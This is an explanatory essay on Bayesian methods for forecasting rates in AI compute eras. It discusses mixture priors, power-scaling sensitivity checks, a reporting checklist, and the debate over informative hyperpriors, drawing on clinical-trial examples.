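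If weights of 9% and 80% can lead to almost the same conclusions, the weight isn't simply the probability that the next era will resemble the old ones. A forecaster setting it has to choose the width as well as judge how likely that resemblance is.

The centre of the vague component also matters. Ratta and colleagues found that moving it changed the trial's false positive rate when the component was only moderately wide. Centring it on 10.6 months, as here, makes an unusually fast era and an unusually slow one equally likely. Someone who expects AI research to speed itself up should move the centre towards faster eras.

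*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a way to avoid choosing the weight by hand, which is to use the smallest weight on the vague component at which the new data no longer conflict with the mixture. Because this requires data from the new era, it can help an analyst once that era has begun, but not a forecaster who has to make a prediction beforehand.

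### Measuring sensitivity by power-scaling

Before relying on a hyperprior, a forecaster can measure how much the posterior depends on it. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, developed a check that needs only one fit of the model:

1. Fit the model in the usual way and keep the simulated draws from the posterior.
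2. Raise the prior density to a power α close to 1. An α above 1 strengthens the prior and an α below 1 weakens it.
3. Instead of refitting the model, give each draw the weight p^(α − 1), where p is the prior density at that draw. A smoothing step stabilises the largest weights and warns when the approximation is unreliable.
4. Measure how far the posterior's cumulative distribution has moved, as a rate per doubling of α.
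5. Repeat the procedure with the likelihood in place of the prior.

Kallioinen and colleagues treat a rate of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal distribution, a rate of 0.05 means that the mean shifts by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. If the posterior is sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood, the two probably conflict. If it is sensitive to the prior but much less so to the likelihood, the data probably contain little information about that parameter.

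In a hierarchical model of eras, a forecaster should scale only the hyperprior, since scaling the distribution of the eras' true rates as well would change the model twice. Doubling α divides the scale of a half-normal prior by √2. With the first two compute eras and a scale of 1, doubling α lowers the posterior median of τ from 0.94 to 0.79, and halving α raises it to 1.13. The posterior mean moves by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which would probably trigger the warning. Scaling the likelihood hardly changes the posterior for τ, so the check correctly shows that the data contain little information about it.

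The check can mislead when there are so few eras. Scaling the likelihood imitates adding observations to each era, not adding eras. If the two eras were noisier, scaling would move the estimate of τ and make the data look more informative, even though there would still be only two eras. A uniform prior on τ always passes the check, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant, yet with two eras this prior gives an improper posterior.

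Power-scaling also tests only small changes to the prior. In a model of bacterial infection in 50 children, Kallioinen and colleagues tried a deliberately unreasonable hyperprior. The check flagged the hyperparameter but not the treatment effects, even though the estimated effects differed from those under more reasonable priors. To learn what happens if the scale is 0.1 or 25 instead of 1, a forecaster has to refit the model. Kallioinen and colleagues also advise against adjusting priors until the warnings disappear. A forecaster who chose an informative hyperprior on purpose should expect a warning and report it.

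### A reporting checklist

Some software already puts such checks together. *bayprior* (2026), a package for clinical trials, produces one document with the prior, a test for conflict with the data, a sensitivity analysis and a robust mixture. A forecast based on AI eras could report:

- the eras and their boundaries, and whether anyone chose the boundaries after looking at the trend
- each era's own estimate and standard error, before any pooling, and the units of the logarithm
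- the hyperprior, the ratios between eras that it implies, and where that judgement came from
- the posterior for τ beside the prior, so that readers can see how much the data changed it
- separate forecasts for the present era and the next one, with the next era's forecast at several fixed values of τ
- medians and ranges, with a mean only if the forecaster can defend a limit on extreme rates

### Is an informative hyperprior a solution?

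Weber and colleagues doubt that an informative hyperprior solves the problem when there are only two studies. They analysed the same trials under five hyperpriors and translated each hyperprior into an expected ratio between two trials' odds ratios. These ratios ranged from 1, for almost no variation, to 23, for the unit half-normal. The Bond and Opera data could hardly change the prior assumption about τ, so it determined how much the two trials influenced each other.

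The kidney-transplant example shows that the choice of hyperprior can decide the conclusion. Weber and colleagues imagined a trial in children with a log odds ratio of 0.50, above the 0.43 limit for judging the new drug no worse than standard treatment. With a hyperprior that allowed almost no variation between trials, the drug was still judged acceptable, because the adult data outweighed the children's result. With hyperpriors that allowed a lot of variation, it was not. A standard test detected no unusual differences between the trials (p = 0.58), so the data were no basis for preferring either conclusion.

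Röver and colleagues accept that the prior has this influence but still recommend the Bayesian approach. They think there is usually no single correct prior, and that analysts with different beliefs may reach different conclusions from the same data. They add that other assumptions, such as exchangeability and the choice of which estimates to pool, often affect the result more than the choice among reasonable priors. This last point applies especially to AI eras, because analysts disagree about how many there have been. The simulations by Friede and colleagues also support the approach, but only when τ is in the range that is plausible under the prior.

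The two sides disagree less about the statistics than about who has to accept the result. A forecaster who must act has to assume something about τ, and setting it to zero or infinity is a stronger assumption than a half-normal prior. But other people have little reason to accept a result that depends on that prior. Data from the first two compute eras favour a half-normal with scale 1 over one with scale 0.5 by only 1.6 to 1, so two forecasters who start with different scales will still disagree after seeing the data. Weber and colleagues propose collecting enough new data to detect a difference between the old population and the new one. A drug company can do that by enrolling more children, but an AI forecaster has to wait for the next era to begin.
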